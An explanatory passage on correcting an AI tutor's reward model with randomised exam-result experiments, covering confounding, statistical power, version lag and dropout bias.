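A tutoring company could regularly use exam results to correct its reward model. For every lesson, it would store the tutor's lines, the reward model's scores for them and the version of the tutor that wrote them. It would also randomly assign some students to lessons with or without a phrase whose score it doubts, such as "let's go back a step". When the exam results arrive, the company would estimate the phrase's effect from the difference between the two groups' pass rates. It would then fix the phrase's weight at this estimate, fit the other weights to all the results and retrain the tutor.

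Random choice matters most for features with low scores. Without it, the tutor would stop using a low-scoring phrase and get no further results that could correct its score, which is known as the hot stove effect.

Adding the new results to the old records would correct the weight too slowly. Suppose students in 1,000 old lessons with the phrase passed at a rate 20 points below that of other students, because tutors used it with those who were struggling. In 200 new lessons chosen at random, the phrase makes no difference to the pass rate. An average weighted by the number of lessons would still give the phrase a penalty of 16.7 points. The company should base the phrase's weight on the random lessons alone, or at least count them much more heavily than the old records.

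This requires many students. With 800 in each group and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points, so a true effect of 5 points would be barely detectable. The company could test a few doubtful features in each round, but not the thousands that a neural reward model may use.

With an exam six months away, the results would also come from an older version of the tutor, but results about a phrase remain useful if the current tutor would use it in similar lessons. Retraining less often would reduce the difference between versions, and a surrogate index could provide estimates until the exam.

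Some students will drop out before the exam and have no result. If a phrase discourages struggling students and they leave, the pass rate among the rest will rise, and re-fitting on exam results alone would raise the phrase's score. The company would need to record dropping out as an outcome too.
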